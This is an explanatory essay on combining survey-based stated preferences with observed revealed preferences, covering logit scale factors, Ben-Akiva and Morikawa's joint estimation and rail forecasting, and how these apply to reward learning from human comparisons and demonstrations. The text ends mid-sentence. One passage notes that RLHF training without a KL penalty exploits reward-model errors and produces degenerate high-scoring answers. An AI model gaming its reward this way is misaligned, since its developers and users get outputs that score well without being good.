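# Combining Stated and Revealed Preferences in Reward Learning

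## Survey answers, observed behavior and the choice model they share

Combining stated and revealed preferences means using both what people say in surveys and what they do to estimate what they want. Economists and transport planners have done this since about 1990, mostly to forecast demand for things not yet on sale. AI developers have a similar problem when they train a system on human feedback, because some of that feedback is judgments about outputs and some is examples of people doing the task themselves.

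*Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, by Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, studies a typical forecasting problem. A rail operator was considering adding high-grade carriages to more of its trains between two Japanese districts, and wanted to know how many travellers would switch from bus and car. The train took two to three hours, while the bus or a car took four to six. Four of the 26 daily trains already had high-grade carriages, at no extra fare.

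Ticket records could not show how much passengers valued the upgraded trains. The four trains were always full, so their passenger counts reflected the number of seats rather than demand. Fares were the same as on ordinary trains, so passengers never had to choose between a nicer carriage and a lower fare. The researchers therefore gave bus and car passengers scenarios, such as 13 high-grade trains a day or a rail journey a tenth shorter, and asked them to rank train, bus and car in each.

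### What behavior leaves out and what surveys add

Those rankings are stated preference (SP) data, which are choices, rankings or ratings that people give in a survey about hypothetical options. The trips the passengers had taken are revealed preference (RP) data, which are records of choices people actually made, with real consequences. Fiebig and Yoo point out in *Econometrics of Stated Preferences* that analysts have to infer preferences from both kinds of data, and the inference can go wrong in either case.

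RP data record choices people actually made, such as buying a train ticket and taking the trip, but they have several limitations. They contain nothing about products that do not exist yet. They often show what a person chose but not what she turned down. In Fiebig and Yoo's example, a survey of working nurses would typically describe the jobs they hold but not the others they could have had. Even when the analyst knows all the options, their attributes tend to be correlated. For example, faster travel usually costs more.

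Brownstone, Bunch and Train (1999), in *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles*, encountered most of these problems when studying car purchases in California. They had to sort the new and used vehicles on the market into 689 categories and take each category's attributes from outside databases. They could match attributes for 607 of the 874 households that reported buying a vehicle. They warn that estimates from such data are often unstable and can have the wrong sign, for example implying that buyers prefer higher prices.

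In a survey, the analyst decides which options people choose from. In one question from the same California project, households were asked which of three vehicles they would buy: an electric vehicle with a range of 80 miles for $21,000, a natural-gas vehicle with 120 miles for $19,000 or a methanol vehicle with 300 miles for $23,000. The question also listed refuelling times, top speeds, emissions and body types. Few such vehicles were on the market in 1993. A good design also breaks the correlation between attributes, so that some fast options are cheap and some slow ones are expensive. One respondent can also answer several questions, which RAND's *Discrete choice modelling* (2006) lists as a practical advantage.

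The drawback is that nothing happens afterwards. Nobody has to buy the car. Brownstone and colleagues add two more specific worries. People may not understand an attribute they have never lived with, such as overnight charging. They may also pick the zero-emission car to register support for clean air, with no intention of paying for one. (Choice modellers call a systematic gap between hypothetical and real choices hypothetical bias.)

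Economists long thought this made survey answers unusable for studying demand. Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train (2019), in *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation*, trace the dispute to 1931, when the psychologist Leon Thurstone described asking people how many pairs of shoes, together with six hats, would be as good as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes. The economists Harold Hotelling and Ragnar Frisch doubted that answers given outside a market could predict market behavior, and demand analysts did not use surveys for about forty years.

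Surveys came back into use partly because researchers in the 1980s began asking people to choose from a menu, as shoppers do. McFadden and others showed that the statistical methods already used for real purchases could also analyze these answers. Ben-Akiva and colleagues give surveys conditional support. Surveys can cover tastes more broadly and in more depth than market records can, but people may not shop the way their answers suggest.

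### The random utility model

Those shared statistics rest on the random utility model. It supposes that a person attaches a utility to each option, a number for how much she wants it, and takes the option with the highest one. The analyst can measure only part of what goes into that number, and treats the rest as noise:

$$U_i = \theta \cdot x_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ lists the measured attributes of option $i$, such as hours and cost. The preference weights $\theta$ give how much each attribute adds to utility. The term $\varepsilon_i$ captures everything else that matters to the traveller, such as a bad back that rules out bus seats, a friend who lives near the station, or a whim.

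Since the analyst never sees $\varepsilon_i$, the model yields probabilities. If the noise terms are independent of one another and all follow the same Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve, convenient because the algebra works out), the probability of choosing option $i$ is the logit formula:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\mu\,\theta \cdot x_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\mu\,\theta \cdot x_j)}$$

The multiplier $\mu$ is the scale factor, large when choices are consistent and small when they are noisy.

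In an invented example, each hour of travel lowers utility by 0.4, each thousand yen lowers it by 0.2, and $\mu$ is 1. The train takes 2.5 hours and costs 10,000 yen, so its measured utility is −1.0 − 2.0 = −3.0. A bus ride of 5 hours for 6,000 yen has a utility of −3.2, and a drive of 5 hours for 8,000 yen has −3.6. The exponentials of these are 0.050, 0.041 and 0.027, and dividing each by their sum gives 42% for the train, 35% for the bus and 23% for the car. The rail operator did not know how much a high-grade carriage would add to the train's utility. If it adds 0.5, the train's share rises to 55%.

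In practice the analyst works in the other direction, starting from observed choices and searching for the weights under which those choices would have been most probable. The algebra also makes plain why correlated attributes do so much damage. Suppose every trip in the records cost exactly 2,000 yen per hour. With $t$ for hours, measured utility is then

$$\theta_{\text{time}}\,t + \theta_{\text{cost}}\,(2t) = (\theta_{\text{time}} + 2\,\theta_{\text{cost}})\,t,$$

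and the choices pin down only the sum in brackets. Weights of −0.4 and −0.2 fit exactly as well as −0.8 and 0, which would mean that travellers care nothing about money. More records of the same kind do not help. A few survey questions in which cost and time come apart do.

Choices also identify only differences in utility, so adding 10 to the utility of every option leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The simple logit also imposes a substitution pattern that Fiebig and Yoo regard as unrealistic. In the example, the better train draws passengers from bus and car in proportion to their old shares, regardless of what the three have in common. Richer models relax this restriction but require more computation.

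### Reward learning in the same terms

AI researchers use "reward" for what economists call "utility". A reward model is a program, usually a large neural network, that assigns a number to an AI system's output, such as an answer to a user's question. The network replaces the weighted sum $\theta \cdot x$ because nobody can write down a short list of attributes that make an answer good.

Developers usually fit the reward model to comparisons, labels saying which of two outputs a person prefers. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who has to write to a professor about a late assignment. One draft apologises, explains and names a new deadline. Another advises saying that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. A labeller marks the first as better. With rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$ for two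 such outputs, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(\mu\, r_A)}{\exp(\mu\, r_A) + \exp(\mu\, r_B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\mu\,(r_A - r_B))}.$$

This is the logit formula with two options. AI papers call it the Bradley–Terry model, and Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, identifies it as the economists' binary logit. With $\mu$ at 1, a reward gap of 1 means labellers pick the better output 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. AI papers have also adopted the scale factor, which they call the labeller's rationality. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) takes its version directly from the choice-modelling literature.

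The other main kind of feedback is the demonstration, an example of the desired behavior produced by a person. The usual recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the two kinds at different stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate demonstrations. They then fit a reward model to comparisons. Last, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so as to raise

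$$\mathbb{E}[\,r(y)\,] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers $y$ from the adjusted model $\pi$. The second is a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, on the distance between $\pi$ and the imitation-trained model $\pi_0$ it started from. Rawat explains that without the penalty, training exploits the reward model's mistakes and ends in degenerate answers with high scores. An error in the reward is more serious than a wrong weight in the rail study, which would have produced a bad forecast, because training pushes the system towards whatever the reward model overrates.

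The standard recipe uses demonstrations to shape the starting model and comparisons alone to determine the reward. Zeng and colleagues observe, however, that both are human choices. A comparison is a choice between two answers, and a demonstration is a choice of one answer from all those the person might have written. In principle, one reward could explain both. But the denominator of the logit formula must include every available option, and nobody can list every possible answer to a question. RP analysts face a much smaller version of this problem when they try to reconstruct which jobs a nurse could have taken.

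### How far the analogy holds

Comparisons can roughly be treated as SP data, but treating demonstrations as RP data needs care, partly because SP and RP are the ends of a range. Choice Modelling Academy's *Revealed and stated preference data* (2025), a set of course slides, places several types of data between them, including experiments with partial consequences, lab-style experiments in the field, and people's own reports of choices they have made.

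Comparisons are close to survey answers. The developer chooses the options, which can include answers no person would have written, and the labeller doesn't live with the results of her choice, such as having to send the email she picks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, describes such labels as judgments made under instructions and time pressure, and notes that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Labellers can also answer strategically, like the car buyer. According to earlier research reviewed in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), annotators who believe their answers will shape a learning system sometimes override their own judgment to instil norms in it.

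But a survey respondent reports what she would want for herself, while a labeller often applies someone else's criterion to an answer meant for someone else. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Even if each annotator is consistent, their labels measure different things.

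The same authors raise a harder problem for the random utility model. If a labeller prefers A in 75% of contexts, the model treats this as a weak preference for A, which is often reasonable. But the labeller may have no view, or may be responding to wording or presentation order, and the model cannot distinguish these cases. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority judgment on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Judgments of harm are contested, though, and they accept that labels on clear differences in quality probably do reflect stable preferences.

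Demonstrations resemble RP data because they are behavior. But a paid demonstrator follows a brief on an employer's time, and someone else uses the result, whereas a consumer spends her own money. Demonstrations also depend on skill, because a shopper can choose any product on the shelf but a demonstrator has to produce her answer, and she may well recognize a better one than she can write. Demonstrations seem to belong somewhere in the middle of the Academy's range.

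Usage logs are closer to the RP end. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) describes a system that shows users three suggested queries. The simplest way to get training data from it is to treat the clicked query as preferred to the other two. Each click is a choice from a known menu by someone who wanted the result, but the data are noisy in ways that filtering alone does not fix. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compared several signals from Meta's assistant and found that "Love" reactions had the strongest positive correlation with users still being active in their second week. A reaction takes almost no effort and is arguably another stated opinion, whereas coming back is behavior. How best to train on such signals is still an open research question, according to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which covers a chatbot in production.

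Log data can also avoid the usual weakness of RP data, because a website can randomise what it shows. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) uses randomised headline tests from the news site Upworthy. When asked which of two headlines it would click, a language model agreed with readers on 53.7% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. After training on click records, the same model agreed on 86.5%. This is good evidence that clicks contain information that prompting fails to elicit. It does not measure a gap between what people say and what they do, because a language model answered the question instead of people.

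To borrow the choice modellers' methods, reward learning needs two kinds of feedback that depend at least partly on the same reward, and a model that can include separate terms for the noise and biases peculiar to each kind. The demonstrations don't have to be purchases. It helps a great deal if the two kinds of feedback also have different weaknesses, as a survey and a ticket record do.

Morikawa and colleagues used the survey to help estimate the weights but made their forecasts with the RP side of the model, because the operator cared about actual trips. In reward learning, there is no equivalent reason to favor a paid writer's demonstration over a paid labeller's comparison. When the two disagree, a developer needs some reason to trust one over the other besides the fact that demonstrations are behavior.

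## Why the same preferences produce different numbers in each source

A survey and a set of purchase records can produce different weights even when the underlying preferences are the same. This is because a logit model measures preferences relative to noise, and the two sources rarely contain the same amount of noise. An analyst who ignores this may see a conflict where there is none, or may combine the sources into a trade-off that nobody holds, which is harder to notice.

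### What a single source can reveal

The noise term in the random utility model follows a Gumbel distribution, and the scale factor sets how widely it spreads. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_i) = \frac{\pi^2}{6\mu^2},$$

which makes the standard deviation about 1.28/μ. Halving μ doubles it.

Now multiply the utility of every option by μ. The option with the highest utility still has the highest utility, so the person chooses as before. But her utility now reads

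$$\mu U_i = (\mu\theta)\cdot x_i + \mu\varepsilon_i,$$

and the new noise term $\mu\varepsilon_i$ has variance π²/6 whatever μ was. So someone with weights θ and scale μ has the same choice probabilities as someone with weights μθ and a scale of 1. No record of their choices, however long, can tell them apart. Fitting a logit model recovers only the product μθ.

In the invented rail example, 42% of travellers take the train whether the weights are −0.4 per hour and −0.2 per thousand yen with μ at 1, or −0.8 and −0.4 with μ at 0.5. The travellers may care mildly about time and money and choose consistently, or care twice as much and choose more erratically. The software reports −0.4 and −0.2 in both cases because it sets μ to 1 by convention. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, warns that this convention does not remove the scale factor, and that analysts need to remember it when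 they apply a fitted model somewhere new. Every option becomes equally likely as μ falls towards zero, while a person always takes the option with the highest measured utility as μ grows without limit.

Ratios of weights do not depend on μ, because it cancels. Both versions of the rail travellers would pay 2,000 yen to save an hour. Choice modellers therefore prefer to report trade-offs, such as the money value of travel time, and are wary of comparing raw weights.

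μ is only partly a measure of how careful people are. Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999) point out in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory* that even if consumers were perfectly deterministic, their choices would look random to the analyst, because the noise includes whatever she failed to measure.

### What two sources can reveal

Suppose an analyst fits one logit model to source 1 and another to source 2, and the people in both have the same θ. For each attribute $k$ that varies in both sources, she can divide one fitted weight by the other:

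$$\frac{\mu_2\,\theta_k}{\mu_1\,\theta_k} = \frac{\mu_2}{\mu_1}.$$

Dividing an attribute's coefficient in one source by its coefficient in the other cancels the unknown preference weight and leaves the ratio of the two scales. The analyst still can't learn either scale on its own, so she fixes one at 1 and expresses the other relative to it. An attribute that varies in only one source can't be used to estimate the ratio, because it has a coefficient only in that source.

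The ratio should also be the same for every shared attribute. Hensher and colleagues suggest plotting the weights from one source against those from the other. If only the noise differs, the points fall on a straight line through the origin whose slope is the scale ratio. The plot should exclude alternative-specific constants because they capture whatever each source leaves unmeasured. Real estimates have sampling error and will scatter around the line, so the plot is a diagnostic aid and a formal test is still needed afterwards.

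In *The Role of the Scale Parameter* (1993), a paper on comparing logit models, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere concluded that an analyst has to rule out a difference in noise before calling a difference in weights real, and they provided a test for doing so. Bradley and Daly summarise one of their results in *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue* (1994). Swait and Louviere combined two survey tasks built on the same attributes. In one, people chose between A and B, and in the other they said whether A was acceptable. The relative importance of the attributes was the same in both tasks, but answers in the choice task were somewhat less noisy, so every raw weight would have been larger there. Someone comparing those weights one at a time might have concluded that choosing makes people care more about every attribute.

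By this standard, much published work looks doubtful. Louviere, Hensher and Swait reviewed many studies in marketing, transport and environmental economics that had reported different weights for different products, contexts or groups of consumers. They judged that in many cases the differences most likely reflected differences in noise. They had developed the scale argument themselves, and their judgment falls short of a demonstration for each study. Still, most of the original studies had not allowed for noise, so they could not have ruled it out.

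Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, also show that an analyst who lets the scale factor vary between two groups may conclude that they share the same preferences when one group is choosing at random. Random choosers have fitted weights near zero on every attribute, so their points on the plot lie along a flat line through the origin. Shared preferences also produce a line through the origin, so the analyst reads the flat line as the other group's preferences with a very small scale factor. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting each group's scale factor and rescaled weights, so that readers can see when a claim of shared preferences rests on almost no information.

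Which source is noisier is not obvious in advance. Bradley and Daly note that one would usually expect less noise in a survey, which shuts out many outside influences, though the questionnaire can introduce influences of its own. In another of Morikawa's studies, which compared actual rail and car trips in the Netherlands with travellers' graded preferences between the two, the weights were proportional and the survey's scale was 0.27 times that of the trips. (Hensher and colleagues gloss this as a noise variance about four times larger in the survey. By the formula above it is the standard deviation that is nearly four times larger, and the variance is about 14 times larger.)

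### What goes wrong when the scales are ignored

Suppose a developer wants an assistant's reward to depend on the quality, speed and safety of its answers. The true weights are 2, 1 and 1. She has comparisons from labellers, with a scale of 1, and demonstrations, with a scale of 0.25. For simplicity, each demonstration is a choice between two options.

Take an option that is one unit better in quality and one unit worse in speed than its rival. Its advantage in utility is 2 − 1 = 1. In the comparisons, people choose it with probability

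$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-1)} = 0.73,$$

and in the demonstrations with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-0.25)} = 0.56.$$

The labellers seem to have a clear preference and the demonstrators hardly any, although both want the same thing to the same degree.

This difference in scale is harmless if the developer only wants to know which option is better, but it causes problems when each source covers different attributes. Leaving safety aside, suppose that quality varies only in the comparisons, because every demonstrator works to the same standard, and that speed varies only in the demonstrations. The developer pools the data into one logit model with a single scale of 1. The comparisons alone determine the weight on quality, which comes out at 1 × 2 = 2, and the demonstrations alone determine the weight on speed, which comes out at 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. In the pooled model, a unit of quality is therefore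 worth eight units of speed, when the true figure is two.

An error of this size changes decisions. Suppose one option is one unit better in quality and four units worse in speed than another. Its true advantage is 2 − 4 = −2, but the pooled weights give 2 − 1 = +1, so a system trained on them would pick the option that both groups of people like less. Collecting more data of the same kind only makes the developer more confident in the wrong ratio.

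Safety is what rescues her, provided it varies in both sources. She fits the two sources separately and compares the weights:

| | Quality | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 2 | – | 1 |
| Fitted to demonstrations | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Demonstrations, divided by 0.25 | – | 1 | 1 |

The safety weight in the demonstrations is a quarter of the safety weight in the comparisons, so the scale ratio is 0.25. Dividing the demonstration weights by 0.25 restores a speed weight of 1 and a trade-off of 2 to 1. Without safety or another shared attribute, an analyst could not determine the ratio. A fitted speed weight of 0.25 could come from a true weight of 1 and a scale of 0.25, or from a true weight of 5 and a scale of 0.05, and the data from both sources would fit either equally well. In practice, analysts estimate the ratio and the weights together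 in a joint likelihood.

This correction works only if safety matters equally to both groups. The same fitted numbers would also arise if the demonstrators were no noisier than the labellers but cared a quarter as much about safety, and dividing by 0.25 would then wrongly multiply the speed weight by four. Bradley and Daly ask for at least two shared weights. One is enough to calculate a ratio, but a line through the origin can always be fitted to a single point, so one weight isn't enough to test the assumption of common preferences.

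Naive pooling distorts trade-offs less when every attribute varies in much the same way in both sources, because all the weights then shrink by roughly the same factor and their ratios roughly hold. One remaining problem is that the noisier source gets too much influence. For closely matched options, the information a choice carries about θ grows with the square of the scale μ. If μ is known to be 1 for comparisons and 0.25 for demonstrations, it takes about 16 demonstrations to match one comparison, but a model that assumes equal noise does not discount the demonstrations.

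Bradley and Daly explain that predictions come out too sensitive or not sensitive enough if the fitted scale differs from the scale in the setting the analyst wants to predict. Scale also matters in reward learning. In the RLHF objective, multiplying every reward by 0.25 has the same effect as making the penalty weight λ four times as large. Noisier labels lead to smaller fitted rewards, so a language model trained on those rewards would stay closer to its starting point even if people's preferences were the same.

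### Noise that changes within one survey

So far each source has had a single scale factor. Bradley and Daly looked inside individual surveys and found that it drifts.

The first data set came from interviews with about 300 bus commuters in Stockholm. Each commuter received nine cards describing possible bus services and arranged them along a metre stick, between a card for the best possible service and one for the worst. Analysts often convert such a ranking into a series of choices, treating the top card as chosen from all nine, the second from the remaining eight, and so on. This yields eight choices from one task, so it seems to provide a lot of data for little effort.

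Bradley and Daly gave each of the eight choices its own scale factor, setting the first to 1. In three such experiments, on service levels, bus stops and vehicles, the factors were between 0.39 and 0.79 for the second to fourth choices and between 0.13 and 0.53 for the fifth to eighth. People seem to know what they like best and to rank the rest with much less care. To check that the method was not creating the pattern, Bradley and Daly generated artificial rankings with constant noise, analysed them in the same way and found no decline.

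Ignoring the drift distorted the trade-offs, as in the worked example. With one scale for all ranks, avoiding a change of bus was worth about as much as shortening the journey by a fifth. With separate scales, it was worth more than twice as much. Estimating completely separate weights for each rank significantly improved the fit again, so the ranks differed in more than scale. The lower ranks may reflect somewhat different preferences, or a different way of deciding. Bradley and Daly advise using only the first three or four ranks and estimating scale factors even for those. A developer who asks labellers to rank several answers and then breaks the ranking into separate choices should expect the same difficulty.

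Their second data set came from a Dutch railway survey, in which 243 people made about 13 choices each between pairs of train services. Here the question was whether people tire. Relative to the second choice, the scale factor was around 0.7 by the seventh, 0.37 at the twelfth and 0.24 from the fifteenth on. (The first choice had a factor of 3.4, but one of its options was plainly better than the other, so there was little room for error.)

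This time the trade-offs hardly changed. The estimated value of an hour's travel was 11.60 guilders with a single scale factor and 11.56 with a separate one for each position in the sequence. A computer had shuffled the pairs for each respondent, so the effects of fatigue were spread evenly over fares, times and comfort levels. If everyone had seen the same pairs in the same order, the model would have underestimated the weights of attributes that happened to vary late in the survey. Bradley and Daly suggest stopping after about ten choices, depending on how hard they are. Shuffling takes almost no effort and seems just as worthwhile for comparison labels.

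### Noise that differs between people

Some people also answer more consistently than others. If everyone shares the same θ and person $n$ has scale factor $\mu_n$, her fitted weights are $\mu_n\theta$, so they are all larger or smaller than average by the same proportion. The usual alternative is to let tastes vary, so that one person cares more about price and another about comfort. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2007) presents a model that allows both. Scale differences are simpler to model because they need only one extra parameter, whereas freely correlated tastes over ten attributes need 55 variances and covariances.

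Fiebig and colleagues compared the models on ten surveys, covering medical procedures, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. By two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters, a model with varying scale beat the model with varying tastes alone in all ten. It better fit people who decide almost entirely on one attribute and people whose answers look close to random. Scale differences accounted for a larger share of the improvement in the medical and mobile phone surveys than in the others. They tentatively suggest that complicated products make some people's choices especially erratic.

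Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, accept that people probably differ in scale but deny that results like these can show it. They object that each fitted weight is a product μθ of scale and taste, which can be split in many ways. If a traveller's fitted weights are −0.8 for time and −0.3 for cost, she may have a scale of 2 and tastes of −0.4 and −0.15, a scale of 1.5 and tastes of about −0.53 and −0.2, or any other combination that gives the same products. Across a population, differences in scale make all the weights rise and fall together, but so would a tendency for people who care about time to care about cost too. The analyst sees only how the products are distributed, and a model with correlated tastes can already describe that.

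Hess and Rose argue that adding a scale term improves the fit so much because it changes the shape of the taste distribution. They used a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in time and cost. Their first model assumed that the weights people place on time and cost are normally distributed and correlated. Adding a random scale factor raised the log-likelihood, the usual measure of fit, by 307 points, which earlier researchers would have taken as strong evidence that scale differs between people. But multiplying a normal variable by a positive, skewed scale factor produces a more flexible, non-normal distribution, and the better fit may simply come from that flexibility.

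So they repeated the comparison with lognormal distributions for both tastes and scale. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so the scale factor could no longer add flexibility. The gain fell from 307 points to 3, and the estimated spread in scale was indistinguishable from zero. The 307 points were therefore not evidence that some Danish travellers were more consistent than others, although some may have been. The same doubt applies to the ten surveys, where Fiebig and colleagues mostly compared normal tastes with a mixture of normal and lognormal terms. They themselves describe varying scale as one particular way for weights to vary.

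Assuming that people differ only in scale is riskier still. When Hess and Rose imposed this assumption on the Danish data, the estimated value of an hour's travel fell from about 38 kroner to under 9. Hess and Train (2017) explain in *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models* that, in such a model, the estimated scale also picks up anything else that makes the weights vary together. A developer makes the same assumption when she gives each labeller a separate rationality coefficient but assumes that they all share one reward, so a low coefficient may belong to a careless labeller or to a careful one who wants something different.

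Hess and Rose's objection applies to scale that varies at random from person to person. They exempt models that tie scale to something the analyst observes, as Swait and Louviere did, or that use separate measurements of how engaged respondents were. The developer in the worked example falls under the first exemption, because she knows which labels are comparisons and which are demonstrations. She still has to assume that the people who produced them have the same weights, at least on safety.

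## Estimating one set of preferences from both sources

The developer in the earlier worked example fitted each source separately and then rescaled the demonstrations. In 1990, Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa published a better procedure, which estimates the shared weights and the scale ratio together from all the choices in both sources. Morikawa and colleagues used it for their rail forecast, and transport researchers still use it.

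### Two equations and one likelihood

The analyst writes a utility equation for each source:

$$U_i^{RP} = \theta \cdot x_i + \alpha \cdot w_i + \varepsilon_i^{RP}$$

$$U_i^{SP} = \theta \cdot x_i + \gamma \cdot z_i + \varepsilon_i^{SP}$$

The attributes in $x$, such as hours and cost, appear in both equations with the same weights θ. This assumes that people trade time against money in a survey the same way they do on a real journey. The terms in $w$ affect only real choices, and those in $z$ affect only survey choices. Survey biases belong in $z$, along with the effects of products that exist only in the survey, such as the extra high-grade trains. Each source usually has its own alternative-specific constants.

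The analyst fixes the RP scale at 1 and puts a scale factor μ on the SP side:

$$P^{RP}(i) = \frac{\exp(\theta \cdot x_i + \alpha \cdot w_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\theta \cdot x_j + \alpha \cdot w_j)}, \qquad P^{SP}(i) = \frac{\exp[\mu(\theta \cdot x_i + \gamma \cdot z_i)]}{\sum_j \exp[\mu(\theta \cdot x_j + \gamma \cdot z_j)]}$$

A μ below 1 means that the survey answers are noisier than the real choices. The log-likelihood of a data set is the sum, over all the choices in it, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option chosen. The joint log-likelihood adds up the two data sets:

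$$L(\theta, \alpha, \gamma, \mu) = \sum_{\text{RP choices}} \ln P^{RP} + \sum_{\text{SP choices}} \ln P^{SP}$$

A computer then searches for the values of θ, α, γ and μ that make this sum as large as possible. If the two equations shared no weights, this would be the same as fitting two separate models. Because θ appears in both, a set of weights that fits the survey well but makes the actual trips improbable raises the second sum but lowers the first, which offsets the gain.

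The formula doesn't account for how much the analyst trusts each source. A source's influence on θ depends on how many choices it contains and how informative each one is, so a large survey can outweigh a small set of records. If hypothetical bias affects a shared weight, surveying more people makes the joint estimate worse. The analyst can guard against this by giving a suspect attribute a separate weight in each source, but then the survey no longer helps to estimate that attribute's RP weight.

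### Fitting the model in three steps

Because μ multiplies θ in the survey equation, standard logit software cannot maximise the joint likelihood. Morikawa and colleagues wrote their own program and described a three-step method for estimating the model with standard software.

Suppose the true weights are −0.4 per hour and −0.2 per thousand yen, a better carriage adds 0.5, and the survey's scale is half that of real trips. As in the earlier example of correlated attributes, every recorded trip cost exactly 2,000 yen an hour, so we cannot separate the effects of time and cost using the records alone.

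1. The analyst fits the survey data alone. This gives the products of μ and the weights, which are −0.2 for an hour, −0.1 for a thousand yen and 0.25 for the carriage. She uses the time and cost figures to calculate an index for every option in the trip records. For a trip of $t$ hours, costing $2t$ thousand yen, the index is −0.2$t$ − 0.1(2$t$) = −0.4$t$.
2. She fits the trip records with this index as a single attribute, alongside any RP-specific terms. True utility falls by 0.8 for each hour of travel and the index by 0.4, so the index gets a weight of 2. This weight is an estimate of 1/μ, which makes μ 0.5. Dividing the survey figures by 0.5 gives −0.4, −0.2 and 0.5, the true weights.
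3. She multiplies all the survey attributes by 0.5, stacks the two data sets and fits one ordinary logit model to everything. This makes the estimates more precise, because the trip records now help to determine θ as well.

In this example, the trade-off between time and money comes entirely from the survey, and the scale comes from the trip records. Neither source could have provided both. The three-step estimates approach the true values as the amount of data grows, but they are less precise than estimates from maximising the joint likelihood directly.

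### Forecasting with the RP equation

Morikawa and colleagues forecast with the RP equation and its constants, and added survey terms only for things that the RP data could not contain:

$$V_i = \theta \cdot x_i + \alpha \cdot w_i + \gamma_{\text{new}} \cdot z_{i,\text{new}}$$

The other survey terms, including the survey's constants, are left out. Terms from the two sources can be added because the estimation has already put them on a common scale. In the invented example with a train, a bus and a car, an analyst who added the raw survey figure of 0.25 to the RP utilities would predict a train share of 48% instead of 55%.

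The rule requires the analyst to decide which part of $z$ is a real effect and which part is bias, and she cannot determine this from the data when the product is new. If passengers overstated how much they would like the new carriages, γ includes both the real appeal and the exaggeration, and so does the forecast. Better records of trips on ordinary trains would not help her separate the two.

The rail study was small. Of 445 usable questionnaires, 190 came from people who said they had no other way to travel. Morikawa and colleagues excluded them from the estimation, leaving 255 RP choices. The 434 SP choices came from only 114 people, the remaining bus and car passengers, who had each ranked the modes under up to four scenarios. Few of them had all three modes available, so the researchers used only the first-ranked mode.

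The estimated scale factor was 1.33, not significantly different from 1, so the survey answers were about as noisy as the data on real trips. The estimated value of an hour saved on a business trip was about 1,500 yen from the RP data, 400 yen from the SP data and 560 yen from both. These estimates are imprecise, and the gap between 1,500 and 400 yen could easily be due to chance. The weight on business travel time had a t-statistic of −1.7 in the RP model, −0.6 in the SP model and −1.4 in the joint model, all below the usual threshold of about 2 in absolute value.

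People's survey answers indicated that more high-grade trains would attract them to rail. In the joint model, going from four such trains a day to 13 added 0.52 to the utility of rail. At the estimated cost weight, this is worth about 1,800 yen to a leisure traveller. The constants differed significantly between the two sources, and rail's was lower in the survey. Morikawa and colleagues suggest that this could be due to survey bias, or to their using only the answers of bus and car passengers, who had already chosen not to take the train.

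They predicted that the extra high-grade trains would bring in 289,387 additional rail trips a year and raise rail's share of travel by 3.9 percentage points, to 77.4%. About 257,000 of these trips would come from cars and 32,000 from buses. Making the trains a tenth faster would add only about 12,000 trips. But the model gave travel time a weight only on business trips, so this last figure includes no response from leisure travellers.

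The model also reproduced the existing numbers of rail, bus and car trips almost exactly. A logit model with a full set of RP constants matches the observed shares whatever its other weights are, as Morikawa and colleagues acknowledge, so this match is not evidence that the forecast was right. Their paper has no ridership figures from after an upgrade, so it cannot show whether the forecast was accurate.

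### Repeated answers from the same person

Nested logit software lets analysts estimate everything at once without writing their own program. A nested logit model sorts options into groups, such as public and private transport, and lets the scale differ between groups. Whitehead and Lew (2016), in *Estimating Recreation Benefits through Joint Estimation of Revealed and Stated Preference*, explain how to adapt it. The analyst lists the real and survey options together for every choice, although the person chose from only one of the two sets. She puts the real options in one group with a scale of 1 and each survey option in its own group, with one scale shared by all the survey groups. The software's estimate of that shared scale is μ. Choice modellers call this the nested logit "trick" because nobody actually chooses between real and survey options.

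Both the trick and the simple joint likelihood have the fault of treating every choice as independent, even when several come from one person. Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007), in *Combining RP and SP data*, argue that a person's answers to several survey questions are rarely independent of each other or of her actual choice.

In a hypothetical case, half of all commuters choose the car 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for reasons the analyst has not measured. A model that omits those reasons predicts that every commuter has a 50% chance of choosing the car and a 12.5% chance of choosing it three times in a row. The true chance of three in a row for a randomly chosen commuter is 36.5%. Three answers from one commuter therefore provide less information than one answer from each of three commuters, and an analyst who counts them equally will usually overestimate the precision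 of her estimates. Morikawa and colleagues warned that correlated answers make the usual standard errors wrong.

Hensher and colleagues replaced the trick with a mixed logit, a model in which the weights vary from person to person. If person $n$ has weights $\theta_n$, the probability of her whole series of choices is

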